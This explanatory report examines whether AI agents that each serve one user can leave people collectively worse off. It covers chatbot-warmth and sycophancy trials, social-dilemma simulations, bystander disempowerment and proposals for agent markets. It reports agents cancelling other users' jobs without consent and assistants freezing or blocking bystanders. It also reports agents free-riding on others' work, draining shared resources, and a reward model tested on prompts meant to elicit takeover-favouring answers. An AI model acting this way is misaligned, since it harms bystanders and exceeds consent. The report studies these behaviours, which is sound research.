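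Developers also do not have to train on raw approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get an AI to take over, and used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. Picking from more answers did not make the chosen one much more or less likely to take over. The reward model therefore did not reproduce users' apparent preference for such answers, but it did not counteract that preference either.

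### Chatbots that act like friends

An assistant can also win approval by being warm. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They set its warmth with a steering vector, a pattern of activity inside the model associated with a trait. Adding the pattern strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. They made five versions, from a cold, formal one to one that joked, professed feelings and claimed to have had its own experiences.

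In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment, however, grew over the month. People with a warm AI were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, a difference that increased with time, and they became keener to seek AI companionship in future. They never rated the warm versions as more helpful.

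Warmth slightly improved people's mood right after conversations, but this effect also faded. After four weeks, warmth had made no detectable difference to loneliness, social connection or emotional health, which the researchers measured with standard questions about depression, anxiety and wellbeing. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations. People nonetheless preferred the warm versions to the cold ones.

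The clearest harm was that about 23 per cent of all participants liked the AI less over time but were sadder to stop using it. The team estimates that giving people a warm AI instead of a cold one adds one such person for every 23 users, or one for every 11 if the conversations are also about personal matters. The researchers derived this pattern from trends in people's ratings, so it falls well short of a diagnosis of addiction. It resembles moreishness in the Kleinberg model, where people carry on after they stop enjoying something.

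Kirk and colleagues also assigned the topics at random. People who talked about their feelings and personal lives for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated British policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had just one conversation, the policy debaters ended with better emotional health and the others showed no difference. This suggests that talking about feelings didn't help, though it may not have hurt either. People were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so this second comparison is only weak evidence.

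Letting the AI remember earlier conversations had no effect on people's health in this trial. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day trial of relationship advice with 992 people, likewise found that repeated use did more than personalisation to make people feel close to an AI.

In another trial, the version of ChatGPT that people used most did not have worse effects on them. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some typed, some spoke to a neutral voice and some to a more expressive one. People spent the most time with the expressive voice, about 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. At equal amounts of use, they ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot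 than people who typed. Adjusting for use makes this weaker evidence than a plain comparison of the groups, because the voice itself affected how long people talked. Still, the result counts against the idea that whatever holds people's attention always harms them.

### Do chatbots make people lonely?

Fang and colleagues also found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, even after adjusting for how lonely they were at the start. They also spent less time with other people and depended more on the chatbot. However, participants chose how much to use it, so something else, such as a bad month, may explain both the heavier use and these outcomes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey that followed users of the companion service Character.AI over time, also links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower wellbeing through reduced human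 contact, but another factor could explain that link too.

Time spent with a chatbot is a poor sign of dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' own accounts of their dependence did not match some of the scales researchers use, especially those based on time.

The harm linked to companion chatbots tends to disappear when researchers assign them at random, and often the benefit does too. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did, and several that link companions to greater loneliness.

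The strongest evidence of benefit is for chatbots that deliver a structured treatment, such as exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* finds better evidence that these chatbots relieve symptoms in the short term than that companion chatbots have lasting benefits. It also notes that some groups of users become dependent or withdraw from people, though no one has established how much of this chatbots cause across the population. The evidence on loneliness in older people is thin. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials with 190 participants, and its estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a very large benefit or a large harm.

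Most people use ChatGPT for practical tasks, but few of these trials examined that use. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (November 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84 per cent of them mainly to get things done. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other.

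The two-week group became less lonely than the other group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They saw more people in person, felt better supported, and spent about as much time working as before. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 among the 442 people who answered a further survey. Mood did not change at either point. General wellbeing did not change during the break, but by the later survey the two-week group felt more competent and autonomous than the other group. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI.

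The people in this trial had chosen to use ChatGPT every day, and a break from it left them slightly less lonely. Loneliness is only one part of welfare, so this result does not necessarily show a gap between what people choose and what is good for them. Someone who accepts slightly more loneliness in return for help with their work may not be making a mistake. The participants also knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers, and 42 per cent of the comments from the two-week group described little or no change in their social lives. The trial excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, and these may be the people AI helps most.

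Zhao and colleagues found that the break helped people who spent many hours on ChatGPT no more than those who spent fewer, although it helped people with older accounts more. If chatbots made people lonely in proportion to the time spent on them, the heaviest users should have gained the most. They did not, which is another reason to doubt that heavy use explains their loneliness.

### How large is the gap, and for whom?

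The measured gap is small for most users. If we picked one person at random from the sycophantic group in the three-week trial and one from the neutral group, the person with the neutral AI would be more satisfied with their social life about 56 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. For loneliness after two weeks without ChatGPT, the figure is about 53 per cent. Neither trial found a difference in general mood.

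Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophancy affected people with strong social ties about as much as those with weak ones, and Cheng and colleagues found no personal trait that protected people from flattering advice. Small average effects like these could add up across the more than a billion people who use AI.

Serious harm is much rarer and falls more heavily on some people. In Sharma and colleagues' data, about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, for instance because of bereavement, abuse or thoughts of suicide. Claude's answers carried a risk more often when users were more vulnerable or more attached to the AI, and these users also seemed to act on the answers more often. Trials that recruit ordinary adults and look after them carefully will include few such people, and none of the trials of AI advice or companionship described here ran much longer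 than a month.

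## How can AIs that each serve their own user leave people worse off together?

Trials of chatbots measure effects on the people who use them. But an assistant that was perfect for its own user could still leave other people worse off, and a trial that followed only users would not detect this.

Korinek and Balwit contrast individual alignment, which they call direct alignment, with social alignment, which considers everyone an AI affects. Social alignment therefore accounts for externalities, which are costs or benefits to people who took no part in a decision. A hiring system that unfairly rejects applicants harms people who never chose to use it. Externalities can also be good, as when an AI tool helps make a discovery that benefits society far more than it benefits the tool's developer.

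A socially aligned AI can still harm some people. When two companies compete, for example, one company's AI may take most of the other's customers. Many societies accept this because competition benefits customers, so Korinek and Balwit count such an AI as socially aligned if it obeys the law. They also acknowledge that society often has no clear preference. If people vote on three options two at a time, a majority may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask an AI to respect only preferences that people generally share, such as a preference for saving lives.

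A directly aligned AI gives other people as much weight as its operator does, so a perfect altruist's AI would also be socially aligned. But Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist who is wrong about what society wants becomes a dictator. Most people care about others somewhat but put themselves first, and their AI agents can do a lot of harm to each other's users.

### Ten agents

Suppose that ten people each have an agent, and that each agent can do something worth 3 to its own user that costs each of the other nine users 1. For example, it might check a restaurant's booking site every second, which gets its user a table sooner but slows the site for everyone else. If k of the other agents do this, the user ends up with

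3 − k if their own agent does it too

−k if their own agent holds back

Acting leaves an agent's own user better off by 3 whatever the other agents do, so ten individually aligned agents all act. Each user gains 3 from their own agent's action, loses 9 from the other nine agents' actions, and ends at −6. If every agent held back, each user would end at 0, but an agent that held back alone would take its user from −6 to −9. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone ends up worse off when each party makes the best choice for itself. The players whose assistants each help them put in one more hour for the rankings face the same problem.

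The outcome depends on the number of users. If all their agents do it, three users each end at +1, four break even, and a hundred each end at −96. Behavior that is harmless while few people have agents can therefore do great damage once many people have them, even if the agents stay the same.

Users' sympathy for each other would help if their agents acted on it. If a user counts each other person's loss at a fraction w of their own, the action is worth 3 − 9w to that user, which is negative when w is more than a third. In the group of a hundred, w only has to be just over 3 per cent for the action to be worth less than nothing, because so many people share the loss. But the agent would have to know about these losses and that its user cares about them. It will not learn this from ratings if users notice only how soon they got a table.

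*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case, in which programs collecting training data for AI models sent some small code-hosting websites so many requests that the sites went offline, though no one had intended to attack them.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes a slower dilemma. In its mathematical model, people repeatedly choose whether to do their share of some work, skip it or hand it to an AI. Handing it over leaves them better off at first. But future AIs are trained on what people publish, and as more of that comes from AI, the AIs get worse at the work. In the model, everyone is eventually worse off on the most important kinds of task. This dilemma remains hypothetical, because AIs have kept improving even though AI-written text is now common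 in news articles and scientific papers.

### Conflict or poor coordination?

A group of agents can do badly for two reasons. Their users' interests may conflict, so that each agent helps its own user in ways that leave the others worse off. Or the users' interests may be compatible, but the agents fail to coordinate, like two friends who want to meet but go to different cafés.

We can tell these apart by asking whether an agent could have done better for its own user, given what the other agents did. If so, it served its user badly, and more skilful service might help everyone. None of the ten agents could have done better, so more skill would not help, and the problem is each agent's goal of serving one user.

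The test misses some coordination failures. For example, an office may keep using a bad calendar program because nobody gains by switching alone. Everyone would be glad to switch together, and nobody would then have a reason to switch back. In the group of ten, by contrast, every agent would still gain by breaking a promise to hold back.

### Losing influence to someone else's assistant

People without agents can also lose out. A manager's scheduling assistant might keep booking the few good meeting rooms, making it harder for everyone else to organise their work. The assistant could cause this problem without detecting it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and proposes a way to measure what such bystanders lose.

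Their measure is empowerment, which is how much a person's actions influence what happens next. If two people are in locked rooms and one has a key, that person has more empowerment, even if they stay where they are. Formally,

empowerment = I(actions over the next H steps; state of the world after H steps)

Here I stands for mutual information, which is how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. Suppose someone is equally likely to step in any of four directions. If each direction leads to a different place, their empowerment over one step is 2 bits, enough to distinguish four outcomes. If all four lead to the same place, their empowerment is zero. The measure doesn't depend on what the person wants, which is useful because an assistant seldom knows what bystanders want.

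Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment over time, giving later moments less weight, and compare two assistants:

disempowerment = bystander's total with a reference assistant − bystander's total with the trained assistant

If the result is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. A theorem gives conditions under which this happens. Some actions give the user more influence and the bystander less. If the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference assistant does, and the resulting losses outweigh anything the bystander gains in other ways, the bystander is disempowered. The theorem is little more than accounting, but it identifies the cause of the harm as the assistant repeatedly taking opportunities to help one person at another's expense, rather than the mere existence of those opportunities.

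To see how often assistants do this, the team simulated a five-by-five board on which a user and a bystander walk towards their own goals. When either reaches a goal, it reappears somewhere else. Boxes get in their way, and an assistant moves them to help the user. The team trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment over three steps, and others to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

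| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box in place because the user never needed to go there. The assistants that produced the 96 per cent figure kept freezing the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistants expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less reason to stop it.

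Both kinds of assistant aimed only to help the user and worked in the same layouts, but their effects on bystanders differed greatly. A developer may therefore be able to protect bystanders by choosing a different way to help the user. This doesn't entirely remove the conflict between user and bystander. The team also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, and tested it in 106 layouts where the user-only version had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant gave the bystander more influence in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user did significantly worse at reaching goals.

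The percentages don't measure how much influence the bystanders lost. The reference assistant also moved at random and sometimes freed a trapped bystander by accident, so a bystander could count as "disempowered" merely because it missed such an accidental rescue. Real bystanders can also complain or ask the manager to release a room, whereas the simulated ones only kept walking towards their goals.

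### Social dilemmas with hundreds of agents

Willis and colleagues studied larger groups in which every agent has a user. They told three AI models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for simple games, with either a selfish or a collective outlook, and then to turn each strategy into a program. This produced 9,216 programs, which could be run in groups of up to 256. The programs played each game for 20 rounds, anonymously and without communicating.

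- **Public good.** In each round, players either keep a point or pay it into a pot. The pot doubles and everyone gets an equal share. In a group of 64, a player who pays in a point gets back only about 0.03 of it.
- **Collective risk.** Players again keep a point or pay it in. If at least half of them pay, everyone receives 2 points.
- **Shared resource.** While the stock is full, players can harvest lightly for 2 points or heavily for 4. If everyone always harvests lightly, the stock grows back and each player earns 40 points over the game. If everyone harvests heavily in the first round, each earns 4 and nothing is left.

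The team then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an outlook. After a set of games, each user compared their earnings with those of another user and sometimes copied that user's model and outlook. The chance of copying was 50 per cent if the two had earned the same, and rose to 73 per cent if the other user was ahead by the largest amount the games allowed. The table shows how well the users were doing after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from 0 per cent for the group's worst possible total to 100 per cent for its best.

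| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In the groups of 64, between 81 and 91 per cent of users ended up with selfish agents. In the public good game, they earned about 1.04 points a round when they could have earned 2. Small groups did better because four collective agents sometimes met by chance and earned a lot, so other users copied them. A group of 64 almost never consists entirely of collective agents.

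This is the clearest experimental evidence against individual alignment as a goal. The agents broadly followed the outlook they were given, and welfare collapsed because users switched to whatever had earned more. But the model leaves out much that might prevent a collapse, such as brand loyalty, the trouble of switching and concern for anything but points. The collective risk game is also partly a coordination problem. If a group is one payment short of the threshold, a selfish player should pay, since paying costs 1 point and brings 2.

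Instructions to serve the group were not always enough either. When all 64 Gemini agents sharing the resource had collective instructions, they achieved only half of the possible welfare. Yet in the public good game, Gemini agents with selfish instructions did well together because they often contributed, while GPT agents with selfish instructions came close to the worst possible result. Models therefore respond differently to the same instruction, and developers can check this before release by running many copies together.

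Agents that decide as they go, instead of following a fixed program, also struggle to cooperate. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) placed leading AI models in two simulated worlds, where each agent could see only its own reward. In one, apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. Some agents stopped cleaning when they saw others doing it, and one noted, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." In the other, apples stop growing back if the agents eat too many, and the agents exhausted the orchard in every trial. The models showed some promise, but none fully resolved either dilemma.

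People in such situations often work out rules, but this takes time. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that AI systems can change their policies in days, while an organisation might need months. AI agents could therefore exhaust a shared resource before people agree on how to protect it.

### One agent each, or one for everyone?

Most office work isn't a pure social dilemma. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five AI models in 77 scenarios in which several people wanted things from a limited supply. It compared teams in which each person had their own agent with a single coordinator agent that served everyone. The agents in the main teams could message each other.

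In the first of four settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of AI use that was too small for all their jobs. For example, four users wanted 288 million tokens (the chunks of text in which providers measure AI use) and had 100 million. In the second, four programmers each wanted a correction included in a software release before a deadline. The third was a fully booked clinic with urgent callers, and the fourth involved group food orders and travel bookings. The table gives results from three of these settings for the two Claude models that the team studied most closely. For the budget and the release, the figures are the value achieved as a share of the best possible. For the clinic, they are how often the agents both found an appointment in time and rebooked the displaced patient.

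| Setting | Opus 5, one agent each | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

Agents sharing the budget did far worse when they could not send messages, at 7 per cent for Opus 5 and 2 per cent for Sonnet 5.

Much of the loss benefited nobody, so these gaps are weaker evidence against giving everyone their own agent than they appear. As the budget teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66 to 10 per cent, and the inactive agents failed their own users as well as the group. Larger teams also scored lower when they used more of the budget on jobs that never finished.

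Some of the gap comes from conflict between users' interests. The budget could not cover every job, so the best plan for the group left somebody's less valuable work undone, and that person might have preferred an agent loyal to them. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so in about half of its runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value overall, but that would not help a user whose job was cancelled.

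Teams did much better when the researchers added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and told it to put the most valuable work first. With this lead, Claude teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, even though every user kept their own agent. In the software release, teams reached 97 per cent when the agents knew the release manager's priorities and a lead dropped the correction that would not fit.

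The agents often failed their own users, most clearly in the clinic. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move a routine appointment, then notify and rebook the patient who lost the slot. Sonnet 5's agents often sent the urgent patient to a waiting list or the emergency department instead, while Opus 5's agents tended to offer a later day. When the facts about a patient were spread over several calls, the Opus 5 agent dealing with that patient had all the facts in 57 per cent of the cases where it failed to book an appointment in time.

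The researchers then gave every agent three instructions: book a visit for the same day and don't offer an alternative, act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller, and make the booking before the call ends. Success rose to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators. The coordinators did not have these instructions, which might have helped them too. Still, each patient kept their own agent, and the group did better because the agents served their patients properly.

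Letting agents talk to each other does not solve the problem by itself. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when they could share notes about patients but not send direct messages (81.0 per cent, against 69.5 per cent with direct messages). In the group orders, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request, such as wanting only a side dish, about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always received the request, but had it in view only 47 to 67 per cent of the time when ordering.

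Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders with a check that stopped agents from paying until they had read their messages. With the check, 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when rerun without it. A shopping site could add such a check without changing whom the agents serve.

### Fifty drivers with the same idea

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, found a collective failure with almost no conflict of interest. Fifty copies of GPT-5.4 mini each chose between two identical roads every morning. The time in minutes on each road was

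20 + 80 × share of drivers on that road

If half the agents take each road, everyone needs 60 minutes. When the agents were told which road had been less crowded the day before, they spread out fairly well and averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added one sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch to that road. About 96 per cent of the agents crowded onto one road, which raised the average to 95 minutes.

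With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. Any one of the 47 could have switched alone and arrived in 26.4 minutes, but they rarely did, even after 100 rounds. They were trying to avoid a crowd on the other road that never formed, and so each kept its own user in traffic. This failure therefore doesn't count against individual alignment, because an agent that served its driver well would have taken the emptier road.

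Twelve groups of 20 people played the same game, half of them with the warning, and averaged about 62 minutes with or without it. Some people usually followed the information and others usually did the opposite, so their choices roughly balanced. Copies of one model lack this variety. When 15 agents and 5 people shared the roads, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes, and the agents averaged 80. If this happened on real roads, the people who let an agent choose their route would have the longer trips.

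The size of the effect depends on the model. The same warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini did better when it could reason before choosing, averaging 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna at its normal reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning and averaged 92 minutes. All the prompts asked agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to reason their way into worse choices.

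The same researchers found that agents also crowd onto a resource when they learn it is working again. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each needed a server to process one job before a deadline. Server A had broken down and recovered, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. In one test, nine jobs remained for the last round, when A could process six and B two. After seeing a record of a successful request to A, every Claude Haiku 5.5 agent chose A in all 24 runs, so B went unused and three jobs failed. Any one agent could have raised its chance of success from six in nine to certain by switching to B.

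Groups of agents using GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread out more and finished more jobs when each agent's prompt contained a different number than when every prompt contained the same one. The prompts didn't say what the number was for. The agents still pursued only their own jobs, but they no longer all reasoned from the same prompt to the same choice.

### Do smarter agents do better?

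If agents crowd together because they reason badly, smarter agents might solve the problem. Whether they do depends on how scarce the resource is, according to *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson had seven small, old language models repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that only a few could use at once, such as charging points for cars. The simplest agents were identical and chose at random. More sophisticated groups combined different models and learned from experience, and the most sophisticated could also sense one another and form factions.

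When the resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents, the sophisticated groups overloaded it more often than the simplest group did, but they hardly ever overloaded it when there was room for more than half. Johnson therefore suggests that a city with seven cars and two charging points should install the same cheap software in every car, but should pay for varied agents that learn if it has five charging points.

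The comparison favours the simple agents, because Johnson set their chance of using the resource to match its capacity. With two charging points, for example, each of the seven cars tries to charge two times in seven, so on average two cars try at once. Overload is also an incomplete measure, since cars that never charged would never cause it.

Johnson also reports that some agents benefit while the system fails. In this game, an agent can win by staying away when the resource is overloaded. With room for only one agent, the resource was overloaded 91.5 per cent of the time, and one kind of agent won 84 per cent of its rounds. These agents could have won most rounds without using the resource, so the result doesn't show that they gained at the others' expense.

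More capable models are not reliably better at avoiding collective harm. Johnson cites a test in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same game, and the larger models did worse. In Ezaki and colleagues' road study, reasoning helped one model, but a newer model did badly even with it. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, the ability to move any box made assistants less likely to disempower bystanders when they maximised the user's empowerment, but made no significant difference when they pursued the user's goal.

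### Does alignment compose?

In November 2026, Gerrit Großmann argued in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of AIs can be misaligned even if each of them is aligned. This is logically correct, since the ten agents in the booking site example are assumed to be perfectly aligned with their users, and those users still end at −6.

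The experimental evidence on how often this happens in practice is weaker. Großmann admits that none of the studies cited for the claim established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. In one of them, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), agents count as aligned if they hold the opinion their model normally favours. The researchers put 50 agents in a group and repeatedly told them what the others thought. If enough agents started with the opposite opinion, the group could settle on it and stay there. This happened with only some pairs of opinions. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, for instance, agents built on the model Gemma always returned to favouring renewable energy. The study shows that AI agents conform, but the agents in it had no users whose interests they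 could serve or harm.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues studied teams of agents that developers had individually trained to be aligned, and warn that such teams can still carry out unethical or illegal tasks. Those agents worked together towards one goal, so the study also provides little evidence about agents that each serve their own user.

Perfect individual alignment would prevent some of the failures in these experiments. A perfectly aligned agent would have left the crowded road, started its researcher's jobs and found its patient an appointment. It would still check the booking site every second, but each of the ten users would be better off by 6 under a rule that bound them all, so the agents would also have good reason to look for such a rule.

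## Could bargaining, markets and law make individual alignment enough?

Societies have long dealt with problems like the one on the booking site through contracts, prices, courts and laws. If these worked well enough, developers could focus on making each AI loyal to its own user and leave conflicts between users to institutions.

### A price for quiet

The economist Ronald Coase argued that when one person's activity harms another, the two can often settle the matter privately if bargaining takes little time or money. Suppose an evening's practice is worth £30 to a drummer, and quiet is worth £50 to the neighbour. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the drummer can't offer enough to buy it. If the drummer has a right to play, the neighbour can pay £40 for silence, which leaves each of them £10 better off than if the drummer had played. The evening is quiet in both cases, and the law decides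 only whether the neighbour has to pay for it. If practice were worth £60, the drummer would play in both cases.

Making the deal also takes time and effort, which economists call transaction costs. If talking it over, agreeing a price and checking that the drummer keeps to the deal costs the two of them more than £20, they won't bother, and the drummer will play even though quiet is worth more than the drumming.

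*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) proposes to remove most of these costs by giving everyone a personal AI agent. Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The agent would learn its user's detailed preferences, such as tolerating loud music on Saturdays but not Sundays, and would bargain with millions of other agents in the background. In one example, the agent of someone whose child has asthma sets a high price for letting delivery trucks into the street. A truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of a detour and takes the cheaper option. If a neighbour goes into labour, the other agents drop their prices to let the neighbour's car through.

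A ban on trucks would treat essential and frivolous trips alike. Krier, following Friedrich Hayek, argues that planners can't know such differences, because the knowledge is held by the people concerned, who often can't put it into words. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, also expects agents to negotiate cheaply for people and check that others keep their promises.

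Krier still gives the state a role. The law sets the outer limit on what an agent may do, the company that provides the agent adds its own terms, and the agent serves its user within those limits.

Some transaction costs are useful, as one reader of the essay pointed out. Effort can show that a person means what they say. Now that AI can produce large numbers of tailored CVs, a tailored CV is weaker evidence that an applicant is serious, and it has become harder to match people with jobs.

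### Loyalty to the user

The case for personal agents also draws on the long-held liberal view that people usually know their own good better than officials or companies do. An AI that pursued its user's good against the user's wishes would need someone else's account of that good, and whoever wrote it would have a say in millions of lives. An AI loyal to its user gives nobody that power. If it makes a mistake, the user can correct it or switch to another. Krier calls this a "massive parallel experiment" and contrasts it with a single central AI, whose failure would be catastrophic. But if most agents run on the same few models, they may all make the same mistake, as the fifty drivers' agents did.

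Meta's Mark Zuckerberg makes a corporate version of this argument in *Personal Superintelligence*, an open letter he published in July 2025. He wants everyone to have a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, that helps them achieve their goals, be a better friend and "grow to become the person you aspire to be". He contrasts this with a view he attributes to others in the industry, that superintelligence should automate all valuable work while people live on "a dole of its output".

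Zuckerberg's plan could still leave Meta with a great deal of power. People can run and change an open-source model themselves, but Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sources. Nolan (2025), in *Fortune*, took this as a sign that the company might open-source less. Zuckerberg also expects people to wear devices, such as glasses, through which the AI sees and hears what they do all day. A company that controlled such an assistant would know a lot about its users and could influence them.

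Krier relies on competition to keep agents loyal, since users will abandon an agent that works for somebody else. This works only if users notice the disloyalty and can easily switch. Someone who has spent five years teaching an agent their preferences will be reluctant to leave unless they can transfer what it has learned to a new one. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of markets with AI agents, also predicts that much will depend on whether agents work within one platform or across several.

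An agent's loyalty also doesn't help people whose choices are bad for them. If the agent of someone who games every night bids for one more hour, that bid will count like any other in the market. Krier answers that other people may profit from a user's good habits and be willing to pay for them. A health insurer, for example, might lower the premium of a user who lets their agent discourage them from buying sugary food. The user could make that decision calmly, when they aren't tempted. But the insurer would have to know what the user eats. Such offers will also come only where somebody stands to gain, and it is harder to think of a company that would pay a lonely user to make friends.

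### Do agents help people who don't use them?

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) found some evidence in *Choose Your Agent* that personal agents can help people who don't have one, rather than take advantage of them. The researchers put 243 people into groups of three and gave them coloured chips, which were worth different amounts to different players. On each of nine turns, one player offered a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. The more a player's chips rose in value, the larger their cash bonus.

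Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an advisor, it suggested a move, which the player could change. As a coach, it commented on the player's draft move. As a delegate, it moved for the player, who couldn't veto the move. Players chose on each turn whether to use the help, and the other players couldn't see whether they had used it.

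The table compares these groups with groups in an earlier study, who played without AI and achieved 54 per cent of the possible gains.

| Kind of help | Change in the group's gains (percentage points) | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 | 19% |

Groups did best with the delegate, although more than twice as many people preferred the advisor. With the advisor and the coach, players often ignored the AI's suggestions or made them more cautious. In the delegate games, people who never used the delegate to make offers gained 22 per cent more than the average player in the earlier study, and slightly more than those who did.

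Neither result is secure. After a correction for testing three kinds of help, chance alone would produce a delegate effect this large about 10 per cent of the time. For the effect on people who didn't use the delegate, the figure is 16 per cent. Those people also chose to play by hand, perhaps because they were good at it. Zhu and colleagues point out that players who went without AI gained nothing in the advisor games, even though the other players' AI offers were about as good and as numerous as in the delegate games.

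The game also suits bargaining unusually well because swaps happen only when both traders agree, the software carries them out at once, and players know exactly what each chip is worth to them. By contrast, the agents on the booking site harm people who never agreed to anything.

### Designing a market for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a large economy of trading agents to emerge by accident unless somebody designs one. They worry about its speed, because automated trading is thought to have caused the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in the stock market. They therefore suggest a "sandbox", a set of markets for agents that is partly sealed off from the human economy. For example, agents might use their own currency, with rules on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crash among agents would do less damage outside. A completely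 sealed sandbox would be useless, because agents could not book or buy anything in the real world.

A separate currency could also make bargaining fairer. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined people dividing up resources in an auction where everyone has the same amount to spend. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if nobody would rather have someone else's purchases and leftover money than their own. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each user an equal budget of agent currency, as in Dworkin's auction.

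Suppose two users have 100 credits each and want the same hotel room, which is worth 60 credits to one and 30 to the other. The first user's agent could pay the second user's agent 45 credits to give up the room, and the second agent could later spend them on something that matters more to its user. Being rich would not help either user get the room, as long as rich users can't buy more credits. The rules for exchanging currencies therefore matter for fairness as well as for stability.

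Equal budgets would also tempt people to invent extra users. Tomašev and colleagues discuss ways for people to prove they are real and unique, such as iris scans or vouching by people already verified. Agents would carry digital certificates of their past conduct, which regulators could revoke. Other agents would help monitor trades that are too fast for people to follow.

Markets could also reward agents for progress towards a goal the public has chosen, such as reducing plastic pollution. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "mission economy". It would give agents a reason to serve the public without changing whom they work for. Somebody would still have to choose the goal and a way to measure it, and pursuing one goal can damage another.

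Supporters of agent markets do not think that aligning each agent is enough. Tomašev, Krier and colleagues have since argued, in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued* (2025), that safety research focuses too much on individual systems.

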